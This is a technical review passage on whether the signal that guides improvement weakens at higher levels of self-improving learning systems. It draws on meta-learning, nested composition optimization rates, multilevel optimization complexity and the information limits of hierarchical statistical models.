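# Does the Training Signal Weaken at Higher Levels of a Self-Improving System? Evidence from Meta-Learning, Automated Machine Learning and Scaling

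## Levels, rounds and training signals

In machine learning, a program changes something about itself, measures whether its results improved, and keeps or drops the change accordingly. Since the 1980s researchers have tried to apply this procedure to learning itself. A system might learn a task, then learn how to learn tasks of that kind (meta-learning), then learn how to improve that learning, and so on with no obvious stopping point. How many levels are worth building depends largely on the feedback. Many may be worthwhile if the measurement that guides improvement is as good at the fifth level as at the first. If it gets worse at higher levels, nearly all the benefit comes from the bottom and the upper levels mostly add expense.

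### Levels

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine its output for each input. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, which calculates the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, then moves all the weights a little that way. In symbols, w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L(w) for the error and η for the step size, which controls how far the weights move. Training is slow if the step size is too small, but overshoots and may never settle if it is too large. Somebody has to supply η because gradient descent does not learn it. A setting of this kind is called a hyperparameter.

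At level 0, ordinary training changes the network's weights. Level 1 changes the step size, and so changes how level 0 learns. It might follow a simple rule, such as halving the step size whenever the error stops falling. Level 2 changes that rule, for example by cutting the step size to a tenth instead of a half. Level 3 would change how level 2 looks for rules.

Kirsch's doctoral thesis on the automatic discovery of learning algorithms, *Automating AI Research* (2025), describes the two lowest levels as an inner loop, which updates the model, and an outer loop, which updates the settings of the learning algorithm after the inner loop has run for a while. For agents that learn from rewards, Kirsch compares learning to velocity, since reward rises over time, and meta-learning to acceleration, since reward rises faster and faster. By this analogy, a further level would have to improve the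 acceleration.

### Rounds

A round is one complete pass of improvement, after which the improved system starts the next pass. Suppose an engineer trains the network, lets the halving rule adjust the step size, and repeats this ten times, each time continuing from the previous result. That makes ten rounds, but the number of levels stays the same because the same rule made every adjustment. Adding a level would mean that something also revises the rule, for example by replacing halving with cutting by a third because networks turn out to train better that way.

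Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both levels and rounds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use it in the sense of levels, for a system that improves its own capacity to improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses it in the sense of rounds, for AI research as a whole, human researchers included, where better AI raises research productivity after some delay and further progress gets harder as capability advances. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 recent papers and found the vocabulary applied to work ranging from a model that revises its own draft to systems that conduct AI research. By their reading, nearly all of the papers study improvement against a fixed outside standard.

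Some recent designs have both levels and rounds. In the notation of *RSIFlow* (2026), a system of language-model agents, the letter gives the level and the subscript gives the round. At round t, a task agent T_t does the work and a meta-agent M_t changes the task agent. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts three levels of improver above the system that does the tasks. The lowest edits the system's training data, its weights and the software around it. The middle level decides the order of those edits and rewrites the procedure that produces each kind of edit. The top level revises the scheduling policy after a round ends. In most of the earlier systems the paper reviews, the improver was a fixed program, so every round ran at a single level.

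The distinction matters because people often propose adding a level when further rounds bring little improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that most self-improvement loops plateau quickly. Self-Refine, in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, does so after a few passes. They adopt a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, under which improvement inside a fixed algorithm inevitably brings diminishing returns, while improvement of the improver might continue without a known bound. In the running example, the halving rule eventually runs out of useful adjustments, and a better rule would make new ones possible. Adding a level only helps, however, if there is a way to tell a better rule from a worse one.

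### The training signal

The training signal at a level is the measured difference in outcome used to judge whether a change at that level is better or worse. In an invented example, a network is trained for 100 updates with a step size of 0.1, then again from the same start with a step size of 0.05. If the final errors are 0.50 and 0.47, the signal at level 1 is 0.03 in favour of the smaller step. The evaluator is whatever supplies the scores. Here it is a set of test examples; in other systems it may be a game result, a suite of software tests or another model acting as judge.

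An evaluator that is easy to run helps a great deal, and most existing systems depend on one. Of 45 recent self-improving systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, 69% used a target that a machine can check with negligible resources, such as a test suite or an answer key. But checking an improver, rather than an answer, means letting it work for a while and then scoring what its products do. That can take substantial resources even when each individual score takes almost none. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on self-improving robots, adds that showing one improvement method beats another requires matched starting systems, experience and budgets. Otherwise, the apparently better method may just have started with the better robot.

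The signal can get smaller at higher levels because each level can only make improvements that the level below has not already made, and sometimes little room for improvement remains. Suppose the best possible step size would reduce the error to 0.46, and the current rule already finds step sizes that reduce it to 0.47. Another rule for choosing the step size can then reduce the error by at most 0.01 more, however good the search at level 2 is.

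The signal can also become less reliable. Networks usually start from random weights, so two runs with the same step size end at different errors. If these errors typically differ by 0.03, a single pair of runs cannot show that one step size beats another by 0.03. Kirsch's comparison with velocity and acceleration suggests how this problem might worsen at higher levels. If each measurement of performance carries independent noise with variance σ², the difference between two successive measurements has variance 2σ². The difference between two successive differences has variance 6σ², and taking differences once more gives 20σ². A system has to take these differences if it estimates its higher-level signals from a single performance record, but not every system has to estimate them that way.

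The remaining possibility is that the signal is as large and as clear as before, but each measurement takes more computing.

A claim that the signal is "undiminished" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. A better rule at level 2 might cut the error by 0.03, as much as a better step size did at level 1, but take a hundred times as much computation to detect. Averaging over many runs makes the signal reliable again but takes more computation. Depth invariance means that the signal does not weaken as levels are added. It covers three separate properties, which are the signal's size, its reliability and the computation needed to detect it. A proof or experiment that establishes depth invariance for size leaves the other two open.

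### What a judgment costs

Computation is the easiest of these to quantify. A trial here is one weight update followed by an error check. Suppose judging one change at any level takes H trials at the level below. Judging a step size then takes H updates. Judging a rule means trying H step sizes, each for H updates, or H² updates in total. In general, a judgment at level k takes H^k trials, so C trials allow C/H^k judgments at that level.

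With a budget of 1,000,000 trials the numbers fall as follows.

| Level | What one judgment scores | Judgments if H = 100 | Judgments if H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | an update of the weights | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | a step size | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | a rule that sets step sizes | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | a way of searching for rules | 1 | 1,000 |

At H = 100, the budget covers only one judgment at level 3, which gives no signal because a signal is a difference between at least two judgments. Having fewer judgments also makes the signal less reliable. If single judgments have standard deviation s, and two candidates each get half of n judgments, the measured difference between them has a standard error of 2s/√n, which is 0.02s at level 1 and 0.2s at level 2. Getting 10,000 judgments at level 3, as many as at level 1, would take ten billion trials.

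By this count, adding a round takes far fewer judgments than adding a level, because judgments add up across rounds but multiply across levels. The 10,000 judgments at level 1 would be enough for ten rounds of 1,000 each.

All this assumes that every judgment runs for its full length, starts from scratch, and serves a single level. Engineers can relax each assumption.

The obvious way to save computation is to use shorter trials. The last column of the table shows that stopping after 10 trials instead of 100 gives level 3 a thousand judgments instead of one. But shorter trials can introduce a systematic error. A step size that looks best after 10 updates may be a poor choice for 100, and averaging over more short runs will not reveal this because they all share the same error.

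Another way to save resources is to reuse data. In one experiment, Kirsch recorded the training of simulated robots under a standard learning algorithm, then trained a second network on the recordings to predict the next actions, without any further interaction with the simulator. The second network itself became able to learn. On several control tasks it tended to need less experience than the standard algorithm, but it stopped improving early, at a much lower level of performance. Old recordings are an easy source of evidence about learners similar to those recorded, but they may contain little information about a learner that would have behaved quite differently.

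The levels can also learn at the same time. Kirsch's general scheme for meta-learning allows the outer loop to carry the model over from one pass to the next instead of restarting it. A single long run can then provide a training signal for every level, because each weight update is also evidence about the current step size and the rule that chose it. The amount of training therefore no longer multiplies with each added level, but it is harder to tell what caused an improvement, which may be due to a change of step size an hour earlier. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on meta-learning since the 1980s, met this problem in a 1994 system that learned continuously without ever restarting. Schmidhuber (2020) recounts in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* that early self-modifications set the stage for later ones, so credit for later gains has to extend back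 to them. His method kept a self-modification if reward per unit of time had gone up since, and undid it otherwise.

Kirsch also points out that an inefficient outer loop can be worthwhile if the learning algorithm it discovers works on many other tasks. Each judgment still takes the same resources, but more users benefit from them.

### Origins, and the regress of levels

The mathematician Irving John Good made the best-known early argument for self-improving machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

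In the terms used here, this is an argument about rounds. Each machine does its designer's job with more skill, but the argument includes no check that the new machine really is the better designer. B. V. Bowden, a British computer scientist, had objected that there was no point in building a machine merely as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good answered that if such a machine were possible at all, twice the money would fairly probably buy ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation for this, and he described the paper as speculative.

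By the early 1980s, programs existed that could rewrite some of their own methods. EURISKO, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, stored its rules of thumb as pieces of code, which it could alter and test like anything else it worked on. According to Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, EURISKO's successes depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and threw out unproductive rules by hand. Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, originally made this criticism. The program thus had an improver, with a person serving as its evaluator.

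In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) stated the idea of levels in general form. He argued that a system that learns how to learn should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and he saw no reason to stop at the first meta-level. One of his proposals applied genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by mutation and selection, to itself, so that evolution would also produce better ways of evolving, with further levels above that. He conceded that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that the available machines were clearly too weak to make one likely in reasonable time, which is unsurprising because each added level multiplies the computation required.

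A stack of levels has to end somewhere, and a person has to design the top level. With meta-learning, people no longer have to design the learning algorithm, but they do have to design the meta-learning algorithm. If another level is added, they have to design that one instead. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "infinite regress of meta-levels". In 1987, Schmidhuber proposed avoiding it by applying the initial strategies to themselves. Such a system is self-referential, meaning that it can change its own improver, so it needs no separate higher level.

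Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, worked out how a neural network could do this. Every connection in the network has an address. Some of the network's outputs select an address and change the weight stored there, and some of its inputs carry the network's own errors and current weights. Since the connections that make these changes also have addresses, the network can in principle change its weights, change the way it changes them, and so on. The paper gave a proof of possibility but no experiments. For n connections, the computation at each time step grows as n² log n, or roughly ten million operations for a thousand connections. Schmidhuber also wrote that "there is no way of making everything adaptive," because the system must always favour algorithms that lead to better evaluations, a rule the network cannot change.

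His Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, uses proof instead of measurement. It may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is more useful than continuing to search for a different one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe this as collapsing all the levels into one. If its axioms are true, this signal is perfectly reliable at any level, but Kirsch considers the proofs difficult to find in practice, especially for a system made of neural networks.

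Kirsch tried a substitute that needs less computation. A randomly initialised network repeatedly modifies itself, and versions that earn more reward get more computing time. No fixed procedure prescribes the modifications. He compared this with a search that used the same selection scheme but changed the weights by random noise, with the amount of noise tuned in advance. When choosing between a lever that always gave a reward and one that never did, the self-modifying network settled on the right lever after about 40 modifications, and random noise did equally well. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, self-modification learned faster. Kirsch takes this as a sign that selection had favoured good ways of self-modifying along with good behaviour. He may be right, but the comparison rests on five runs and a simple competitor. The experiment scores only reward on the task,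 so selection doesn't favour a better way of self-modifying until the versions it produces earn more reward.

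## Nested optimization: when the convergence rate does not depend on the number of levels

A change at a high level affects the outcome only through the levels below it. In the running example, a number x in the level-2 rule (say, how sharply it cuts the step size) determines the step size, which determines the trained weights, which determine the error. Optimization theory models the outcome of such a chain as a composition of T functions, F(x) = f_1(f_2(…f_T(x)…)), and the task is to find an x that makes F small. Nobody has exact formulas for the functions, so an algorithm can only give each one an input and get back a noisy value and a noisy slope. With T = 1, this is ordinary gradient descent with noisy gradients.

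Papers on this problem call each function a level. The functions don't learn anything, so the model leaves out much of what happens in a stack of learners. But it isolates the useful question of whether finding a good x takes more samples when its effect passes through more noisy steps.

### Why noisy inner values bias the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of a composition is a product of slopes. For three functions of a single number,

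∇F(x) = ∇f_3(x) · ∇f_2(f_3(x)) · ∇f_1(f_2(f_3(x))).

The first factor is a slope at x, and the algorithm has the exact value of x. The other two are slopes at f_3(x) and f_2(f_3(x)), and the algorithm has only noisy estimates of those points.

Plugging the estimates in generally gives a biased gradient, because their errors don't average out. For example, if f_2(x) = x and f_1(u) = u³, the true gradient of f_1(f_2(x)) at x = 1 is 3. Suppose that samples of f_2 come out as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, averaging to the correct value of 1. The slope of f_1 is 3u², which is 0.75 at the first value and 6.75 at the second, for an average of 3.75. Averaging more slopes calculated this way reduces the noise but not the bias of 0.75. Averaging 100 samples of f_2 before calculating the slope reduces the bias to 0.0075, but then every gradient takes 100 samples.

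In longer chains, bias in one function's output becomes an input error for the next. If the middle function squares its input, the samples 0.5 and 1.5 become 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25, while the true value is 1. The outermost function then receives an input that is wrong on average, even if the squaring adds no noise.

### Two algorithms and their rates

Yang, Wang and Fang (2018), in *Multi-Level Stochastic Gradient Methods for Nested Composition Optimization*, dealt with this by keeping a running average of each inner value, updated with a new sample at every iteration. Each average has to follow an input that is itself changing, so it adapts faster than the average that feeds it, and x changes slowest of all. x has to change more slowly as the chain gets longer. For the basic version with T functions, the error after n samples shrinks as n^(−1/2^T), so halving it takes 4 times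 as many samples with one function, 16 times as many with two and 256 times as many with three.

Their accelerated version, for smooth functions, uses extrapolation to make the running averages more accurate. It needs about (1/ε)^((7+T)/2) samples to reach accuracy ε, meaning a point where the gradient of F has expected size at most ε. This is the usual target for functions with many valleys, where finding the deepest one may be infeasible. The rate depends on the number of levels, T, which appears in the exponent.

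Balasubramanian, Ghadimi and Nguyen (2022), in *Stochastic Multi-level Composition Optimization Algorithms with Level-Independent Convergence Rates*, removed the number of levels, T, from the exponent. Their algorithm needs about (1/ε)^4 samples for a chain of any length, the same as for a single function. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, the two rates compare as follows.

| Functions in the chain (T) | Samples at (1/ε)^((7+T)/2) | Samples at (1/ε)^4 |
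|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 9 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

The algorithm keeps track of x, an estimate w_i of each inner value, and a running average of the gradient. At each iteration it moves x a short way against the averaged gradient. It also samples the value and slope of every function once, at the current estimates, multiplies the slopes together and mixes the product into the averaged gradient with a small weight τ. Finally it updates the estimates:

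w_i ← (1 − τ)·w_i + τ·G_i + J_i·(latest change in w_{i+1}).

Here G_i is the sampled value, J_i is the sampled slope, and w_{i+1} is the input to f_i, which is x for the innermost function. The first two terms are an ordinary running average. Alone, this average lags behind the current value of f_i, because most of its weight is on samples taken at earlier inputs. The last term makes a linear correction by adding the slope times the latest change in the input.

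Suppose f_i(v) = 3v and the estimate is 6, which is correct for v = 2. The input then moves to 2.1, so the correct value becomes 6.3. A running average of samples taken only at v = 2 stays at 6. The correction adds 3 × 0.1, which brings the estimate to 6.3. For a curved function some error remains, but it is proportional to the square of the move, so small moves leave very little error.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also analysed a version without the correction. In that version, noise in one estimate disturbs the input of the next function, which adds too much error at every iteration unless the algorithm averages a batch of samples each time. It needs about (1/ε)^6 samples in total, or a million at ε = 0.1. This rate is also independent of the number of levels, but it is better than that of Yang and colleagues' accelerated method only for chains of more than five functions. With the correction,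 the algorithm needs only one sample per iteration, and every estimate can use the same weight τ, so none has to update more slowly than another. Halving ε then takes 16 times as many samples, whatever the length of the chain.

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their algorithm with the accelerated method on a regression problem that penalises losses above the average loss. This is a chain of three functions, because the penalty depends on an average that must be estimated first. Their algorithm reached smaller gradients with 100, 500 and 1,000 variables. All the runs had T = 3, so the experiment does not test whether the number of samples needed stays the same as the chain gets longer.

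### What the proof assumes

The proof has four main assumptions:

- The functions and their slopes are smooth, in the sense that a small change in the input causes at most a proportionate change in either. A neural network built from sigmoid units satisfies this. One built from the more common ReLU units does not, because their slope jumps at zero.
- The sampled values and slopes are unbiased, or right on average, at whatever input the algorithm supplies.
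- Their variance is bounded.
- The noise in each function is independent of the noise in the others, and the noise in a function's value is independent of the noise in its slope.

The sampled slopes need to be independent because the algorithm multiplies them. If two slopes are each 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability and vary independently, their product averages the correct value of 1. If they are always equal, the product averages 1.25, and taking more samples doesn't remove the error.

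Of the four assumptions, independence seems the hardest to satisfy in a stack of learners. When every level learns from the same long training run, a lucky stretch makes both the step size and the rule that chose it look good. Yang and colleagues allow the noise in different functions to be related, as long as each function's samples are right on average given the earlier draws. *A Projection-free Algorithm for Constrained Stochastic Multi-level Composition Optimization* (2022) reaches a level-independent rate for problems where x must stay inside a given region, without the usual step of projecting x back into it. It keeps the independence assumption and describes it as essential.

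### Products of sensitivities

The table omits constants that depend on T. The full bound of Balasubramanian and colleagues is of order c^T·T^4/ε^4, where c depends on the noise in the samples and the sensitivity of the functions. A function's sensitivity is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Each function that an error in an inner value passes through can multiply the error by up to that function's sensitivity. Ten functions with a sensitivity of 1.2 can multiply the error by 1.2^10, or about 6.2, whereas ten with a sensitivity of 0.8 reduce it to at most 0.8^10, or about 0.11, of its original size.

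Low sensitivities shrink the errors, but they also shrink the signal. If no slope exceeds 0.8, the gradient after ten functions is at most 0.11, however much room for improvement there is. A target of ε = 0.1 is then almost met before x has moved. Real progress requires a smaller ε, and the number of samples rises as the fourth power of 1/ε.

Noise can also accumulate when the average slope is exactly 1. Suppose each sampled slope is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The product of the slopes of T functions has mean 1 and variance 1.25^T − 1, which is 0.25 for one function and about 8.3 for ten. Estimating the mean product to the same precision therefore takes about 33 times as many samples for ten functions as for one.

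These bounds are for the worst case, and actual problems may be much easier. The constants in the older method also grow exponentially with T, so the table's comparison is fair in that respect. Still, the exponential growth may be unavoidable. *Optimal Algorithms for Convex Nested Stochastic Composite Optimization* (2020) obtains level-independent rates for convex problems, which have a single valley, and remarks that geometric growth "appears to be an inevitable feature" of nested functions. A level-independent rate therefore means only that depth does not change how quickly the computation grows as the target gets stricter. The computation needed for any one target can still grow exponentially with depth, and the gradient can shrink exponentially.

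### When each level is an optimization problem

In the running example, one function in the chain is a whole training run. Its ideal output is the best set of weights for a given setting, such as the step size, and no algorithm can sample those weights directly. An algorithm can only train for a while and stop, which leaves an error that is not zero on average, so the unbiasedness assumption fails.

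The two-level version of this problem is to minimize f(x, y*(x)), where y*(x) is the y that minimizes a second function g(x, y). For instance, x could be a hyperparameter, g the error on the training examples and f the error on the test examples. Pan and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, give the gradient as

∇_x f − J·H⁻¹·∇_y f,

where H is the curvature of g in y, and J measures how the slope of g in y changes with x. The second term accounts for the way the inner solution shifts when x changes. If g(x, y) = ½hy² − xy, for example, the solution is y = x/h, so raising x by 1 moves it by 1/h. With a curvature of h = 0.1 it moves by 10. An inner problem with a flat bottom is therefore a highly sensitive link in the chain. The inverse is a further source of bias. If samples of h are 0.5 and 1.5, their average is 1, but their inverses average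 1.33.

Gu, Wu and Yang (2026) proved that any two-level optimization algorithm that can sample only noisy gradients, with no direct measurements of curvature, needs on the order of κ^8/ε^6 samples in the worst case, where κ is the ratio of the inner problem's greatest curvature to its smallest. For a single level, the exponent of 1/ε is 4, which earlier work proved is the best possible. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and κ, adding one nested optimization problem therefore raises the count from 10,000 to 1,000,000. If κ is 10, the factor κ^8 multiplies the two-level count by a hundred million.

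The extra samples are needed to estimate curvature from the difference between two noisy gradients. Noise swamps the difference if the two points are close together, but the slope between them is a poor guide to the local curvature if they are far apart. Pan and Yang showed that the best trade-off requires about (1/ε)^(4+2/p) samples, where p is the number of orders of smoothness of the inner problem. The exponent is 6 at p = 1 and 4.5 at p = 4. It returns to 4 if the algorithm can sample curvature directly, so adding an optimization level need not worsen the rate when the feedback includes information about curvature. These theorems require an inner problem with a single valley that curves upward everywhere, which neural network training does not have.

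### Three levels and more

*A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* (Giovannelli, Kent and Vicente, 2025) presents the first stochastic gradient method for three nested optimization problems. The method runs K steps on the lowest problem before each step on the middle one, and J steps on the middle problem before each step on the top one. The lowest and middle problems must each have a single minimum. The exact version of the method uses third derivatives, because the middle problem's gradient includes second derivatives of the lowest problem, and the top problem's gradient must account for how those change.

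After I steps at the top, the average squared gradient falls as 1/√I, which matches the best known rate for two levels. But the guarantee requires K to grow as J⁴·I. If we ignore constants, reaching a gradient of 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps at the top, and K must also be about 10,000 even with J = 1, which makes 100 million steps at the lowest level. The step counts multiply across levels, as the trials do in the H^k calculation. Giovannelli and colleagues explain that errors at the lowest level propagate upward, and leave open how the extra steps would be divided among more than three levels.

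This makes published rates easy to misread. *First-order Constrained Trilevel Optimization Over Distributed Networks for Robust Coreset Selection* (Jiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists several two-level and three-level methods with the same convergence rate, including the method of Giovannelli and colleagues. That method's rate counts only steps at the top level. The sensitivities are also less well understood with three levels. According to *On computing Goldstein approximate second-order stationary points of structured nonsmooth nonconvex programs* (2026), it is not yet clear how large the smoothness constant of a three-level objective can be.

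A third level can still be useful. Giovannelli and colleagues tuned regression models on three data sets covering wine quality and California house prices, with a regularization setting at the top level, the model's parameters in the middle and worst-case disturbances of the data at the bottom. When tested on noisy inputs, the three-level version was more consistently accurate than versions without the top or bottom level, although the two-level versions had competitive running times. The three-level method used approximations to avoid third derivatives, which are impractical to calculate for large data sets.

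A cruder approach works for any number of levels, at least without noise. *A Gradient Method for Multilevel Optimization* (2021) replaces each lower problem with a fixed number of descent steps and differentiates through them, which in machine learning would give a meta-gradient. The approximate problem approaches the original as the number of steps increases. This turns nested optimization back into a composition of known functions, but the number of functions depends on the number of steps as well as the number of levels. With three levels and ten steps for each lower problem, ten middle steps involve a hundred steps at the bottom. If each of a hundred successive steps had a sensitivity of 1.2, an error in the first could grow by a factor of about 80 million.

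### Worst-case complexity

All these methods look for a point where the gradient is small. Finding the true optimum is much harder, and can get harder with every level. The standard results concern multilevel linear programs, in which k players choose in turn. Each player minimizes a linear cost subject to linear constraints, knowing that the later players will do the same. The problem is to decide whether the first player can keep their cost below a given threshold.

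With one player this is ordinary linear programming, which computers can solve in polynomial time, so the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that each additional player moves the problem at least one step up the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of problem classes. The first step above polynomial time is NP, which contains questions like "is there a choice that works?", where a proposed choice is easy to check. The next step asks whether there is a choice that works against every reply, and each further step adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". Jeroslow's proof converts a logical formula with k such alternating blocks into a linear program with k + 1 levels, whose optimal value is 0 if the formula is true and 1 if it is false. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) proved in *Decision Problems in Multilevel Linear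 Programming* that k levels are never harder than step k − 1. If the steps of the hierarchy are distinct, as complexity theorists generally believe, every added level makes the problem strictly harder. For problems with yes-or-no variables, Jeroslow's result puts k levels at step k, as *A Unified Framework for Multistage and Multilevel Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) recounts.

Sometimes adding one level makes a problem abruptly harder. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming*, studied the simpler question of whether any valid solution exists. If all variables are bounded and no player's constraints involve later players' choices, this question is solvable in polynomial time for up to four levels. At five levels it jumps to step four of the hierarchy. The difficulty of a problem with a few levels may therefore be a poor guide to its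 difficulty with one more.

These results probably overstate the difficulty for a stack of learners, because they concern exact solutions in the worst case and depend on the players having different costs. If every player minimized the same cost under the same constraints, the problem would reduce to one ordinary linear program. The levels of a learning system fall between these two cases, because they all serve the same final purpose, but level 0 typically reduces the error on the training examples while level 1 uses the error on the test examples.

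Jiao, Yang and Huang (2026) write in *Federated Soft Poly-Level Learning Over a Distributed Network with Guaranteed Convergence* that problems with four or more levels remain largely unexplored. They point out that the running time of nested solutions multiplies with every extra level. Their method therefore turns each lower problem into a soft constraint, which a solution may miss by a set tolerance, and uses a few gradient steps to approximate the lower problem's solution. This saves a great deal of computation, but it means evaluating the upper levels' settings on unfinished runs, which introduces the same systematic error as shorter trials.

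## Hierarchical statistical models: how much data reveals about each level

The measurements at the bottom level limit how much any algorithm can learn about the levels above. Statisticians can calculate this limit with hierarchical models, in which observations depend on parameters, parameters depend on hyperparameters, and there may be further levels above those.

Gelman, Carlin and colleagues, in *Hierarchical models*, use a sample of hospitals as an example. Each hospital has its own parameter, such as the true survival rate of its patients. These rates vary around the average for all hospitals in the population. That average is a hyperparameter, which in statistics means a parameter of the distribution that other parameters come from. Nobody observes any hospital's true rate, but the patients' records contain evidence about the population average. In meta-learning, the tasks correspond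 to the hospitals, and whatever the tasks have in common corresponds to the hyperparameter.

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who also made the argument about ultraintelligent machines. *Hierarchical Models and Information Measures* (Cozzi, 2010) recounts that Good thought it hardly realistic to give a probability as a single exact number, such as 0.304657 for rain tomorrow. A forecaster is also unsure of the probability, and can express this as a probability distribution over probabilities. The forecaster can then add a third level to express uncertainty about that distribution, and so on.

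### Why information falls with distance from the data

Let X be the observations, θ_1 the parameters they depend on directly, θ_2 the hyperparameters that determine the distribution of θ_1, and so on. An ordinary learner at level 0 estimates θ_1, and a meta-learner at level 1 estimates θ_2. The mutual information I(θ; X) is the average amount by which observing X reduces uncertainty about θ, and it is zero if the two are independent. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

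The statisticians Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot proved in 1981 that data never carry more information about a higher level of a hierarchical model than about a lower one. For mutual information, the proof is short and requires only that each level affect the data solely through the level below. In the running example, this means that someone who already knows the step size learns nothing more about the rule from the error, or in symbols, I(θ_2; X | θ_1) = 0.

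There are two ways to divide up the information that X carries about θ_1 and θ_2 together:

I(θ_1; X) + I(θ_2; X | θ_1) = I(θ_2; X) + I(θ_1; X | θ_2).

The second term on the left is zero, which leaves

I(θ_1; X) = I(θ_2; X) + I(θ_1; X | θ_2).

Since the last term cannot be negative, X carries at least as much information about θ_1 as about θ_2. This is the data-processing inequality, and the same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring levels. The last term is also the exact size of the loss, which is the information the data would still provide about the parameters if the hyperparameters were already known. Cozzi points out another consequence, that the data carry no more information about all the levels together than about θ_1 alone, so adding levels to a model can organise the information better but cannot increase it.

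Goel and DeGroot's theorem covers a much broader class of measures, the f-divergences, which compare the probability of each possible value before and after seeing the data. By all of these measures, beliefs about higher levels change less, both for every data set and on average. Goel also proved that two different data sets lead to more similar conclusions at higher levels.

Some other measures, such as the absolute reduction in variance, can reverse the order. Suppose θ_2 has variance 100, θ_1 is a tenth of θ_2 plus noise of variance 1, and X is θ_1 plus noise of variance 1. Observing X reduces the variance of θ_1 from 2 to 0.67 and that of θ_2 from 100 to 67. The reduction is much larger for θ_2, but only because θ_2 is on a larger scale. Observing X removes two thirds of the variance of θ_1 and one third of the variance of θ_2.

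### One observation, four levels

In a simple example, all quantities follow normal distributions. The top value, θ_4, has variance 6, and each step down adds independent noise of variance 1, so a single observation X has variance 10. Predicting X from θ_k leaves an error variance of k, because k noisy steps separate the two. For normal distributions, the information X provides about θ_k is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of X's variance to this error variance, or ½ ln(10/k).

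| Quantity | Information from one observation (nats) | Share of its variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| θ_1 | 1.15 | 90% |
| θ_2 | 0.80 | 80% |
| θ_3 | 0.60 | 70% |
| θ_4 | 0.46 | 60% |

The signal about θ_4 is less than half as strong as the signal about θ_1, but the decline is slow and gets slower. If each step instead replaced half of the variance with fresh noise, the decline would be much faster, and the four values would be 0.35, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.03 nats. If the steps added no noise, no information would be lost. The theorem therefore gives only the direction of the change, and its speed depends on how noisy the steps are.

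Mutual information is symmetric, so a value that can barely be inferred from the data also barely affects the data. Knowing θ_1 exactly would reduce the error variance in predicting X from 10 to 1, while knowing θ_4 would reduce it only to 4. For a single task, a mistake at the top level is therefore harder to detect but also less harmful. The total harm can still be large if the same θ_4 affects a million tasks.

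Engineers can avoid some of the loss by recording intermediate values. Observing θ_3 directly would give 0.97 nats of information about θ_4, about twice as much as X does. In the running example, this would mean logging the step sizes a rule chooses. The log shows how the rule behaves, but the final error is still needed to judge whether that behaviour is good.

### Many observations in a tree

Now suppose every value in the hierarchy has b children, each equal to its parent plus independent noise of variance 1, and the observations are at the bottom. To estimate a parent, average the estimates of its children. If each child's estimate has error variance v, it differs from the parent by an amount with variance 1 + v, and averaging b of them gives

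v_next = (1 + v)/b.

The observations are exact, so v starts at 0. With b = 4, the error variance is 0.25 one level up, then 0.31, 0.33 and 0.33, and it never exceeds 1/3. With b = 1, it grows by 1 at every level. Branching therefore makes reliability practically independent of depth, but the number of observations grows as 4^k, from 4 for one level to 256 for four and about a million for ten. The resources needed to judge a change at level k grow exponentially in the same way.

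The system needs that many observations only to estimate every value in the tree well. To estimate the top value alone, it is better to give that value many children, each with a single line of descendants. Each observation then differs from the top value by an amount with variance k, so N observations give an error variance of k/N. With four levels, about 12 observations arranged this way estimate the top value as well as the 256 in the tree. Spreading all 256 over separate branches would reduce the error variance from 0.33 to 0.016.

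Researchers planning a medical trial with a fixed number of patients face the same choice when they decide how many hospitals to include. If the aim is to learn about hospitals in general, one patient in each of 100 hospitals gives more information than 25 patients in each of four. For a stack of learners, this suggests testing a high-level change briefly on many different tasks instead of thoroughly on a few. However, the calculation assumes that a brief test is right on average, which is often false when testing a learner.

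### The blessing of abstraction

Learners sometimes acquire general knowledge before specific knowledge. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) call this the "blessing of abstraction" in *Learning a Theory of Causality*. They wanted to know whether a child could learn the general concept of cause from experience or whether it had to be innate.

They simulated an ideal learner that observes 50 separate causal systems, each with four variables. For each system, the learner has to work out which of 543 possible structures describes how the variables influence each other. It also has to work out which of 691 general theories applies to all the systems. In the correct theory, some variables are interventions, like a switch that a person flips. Nothing else in the system influences an intervention, and it directly influences at most one other variable. The learner begins by treating all the theories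 as equally likely.

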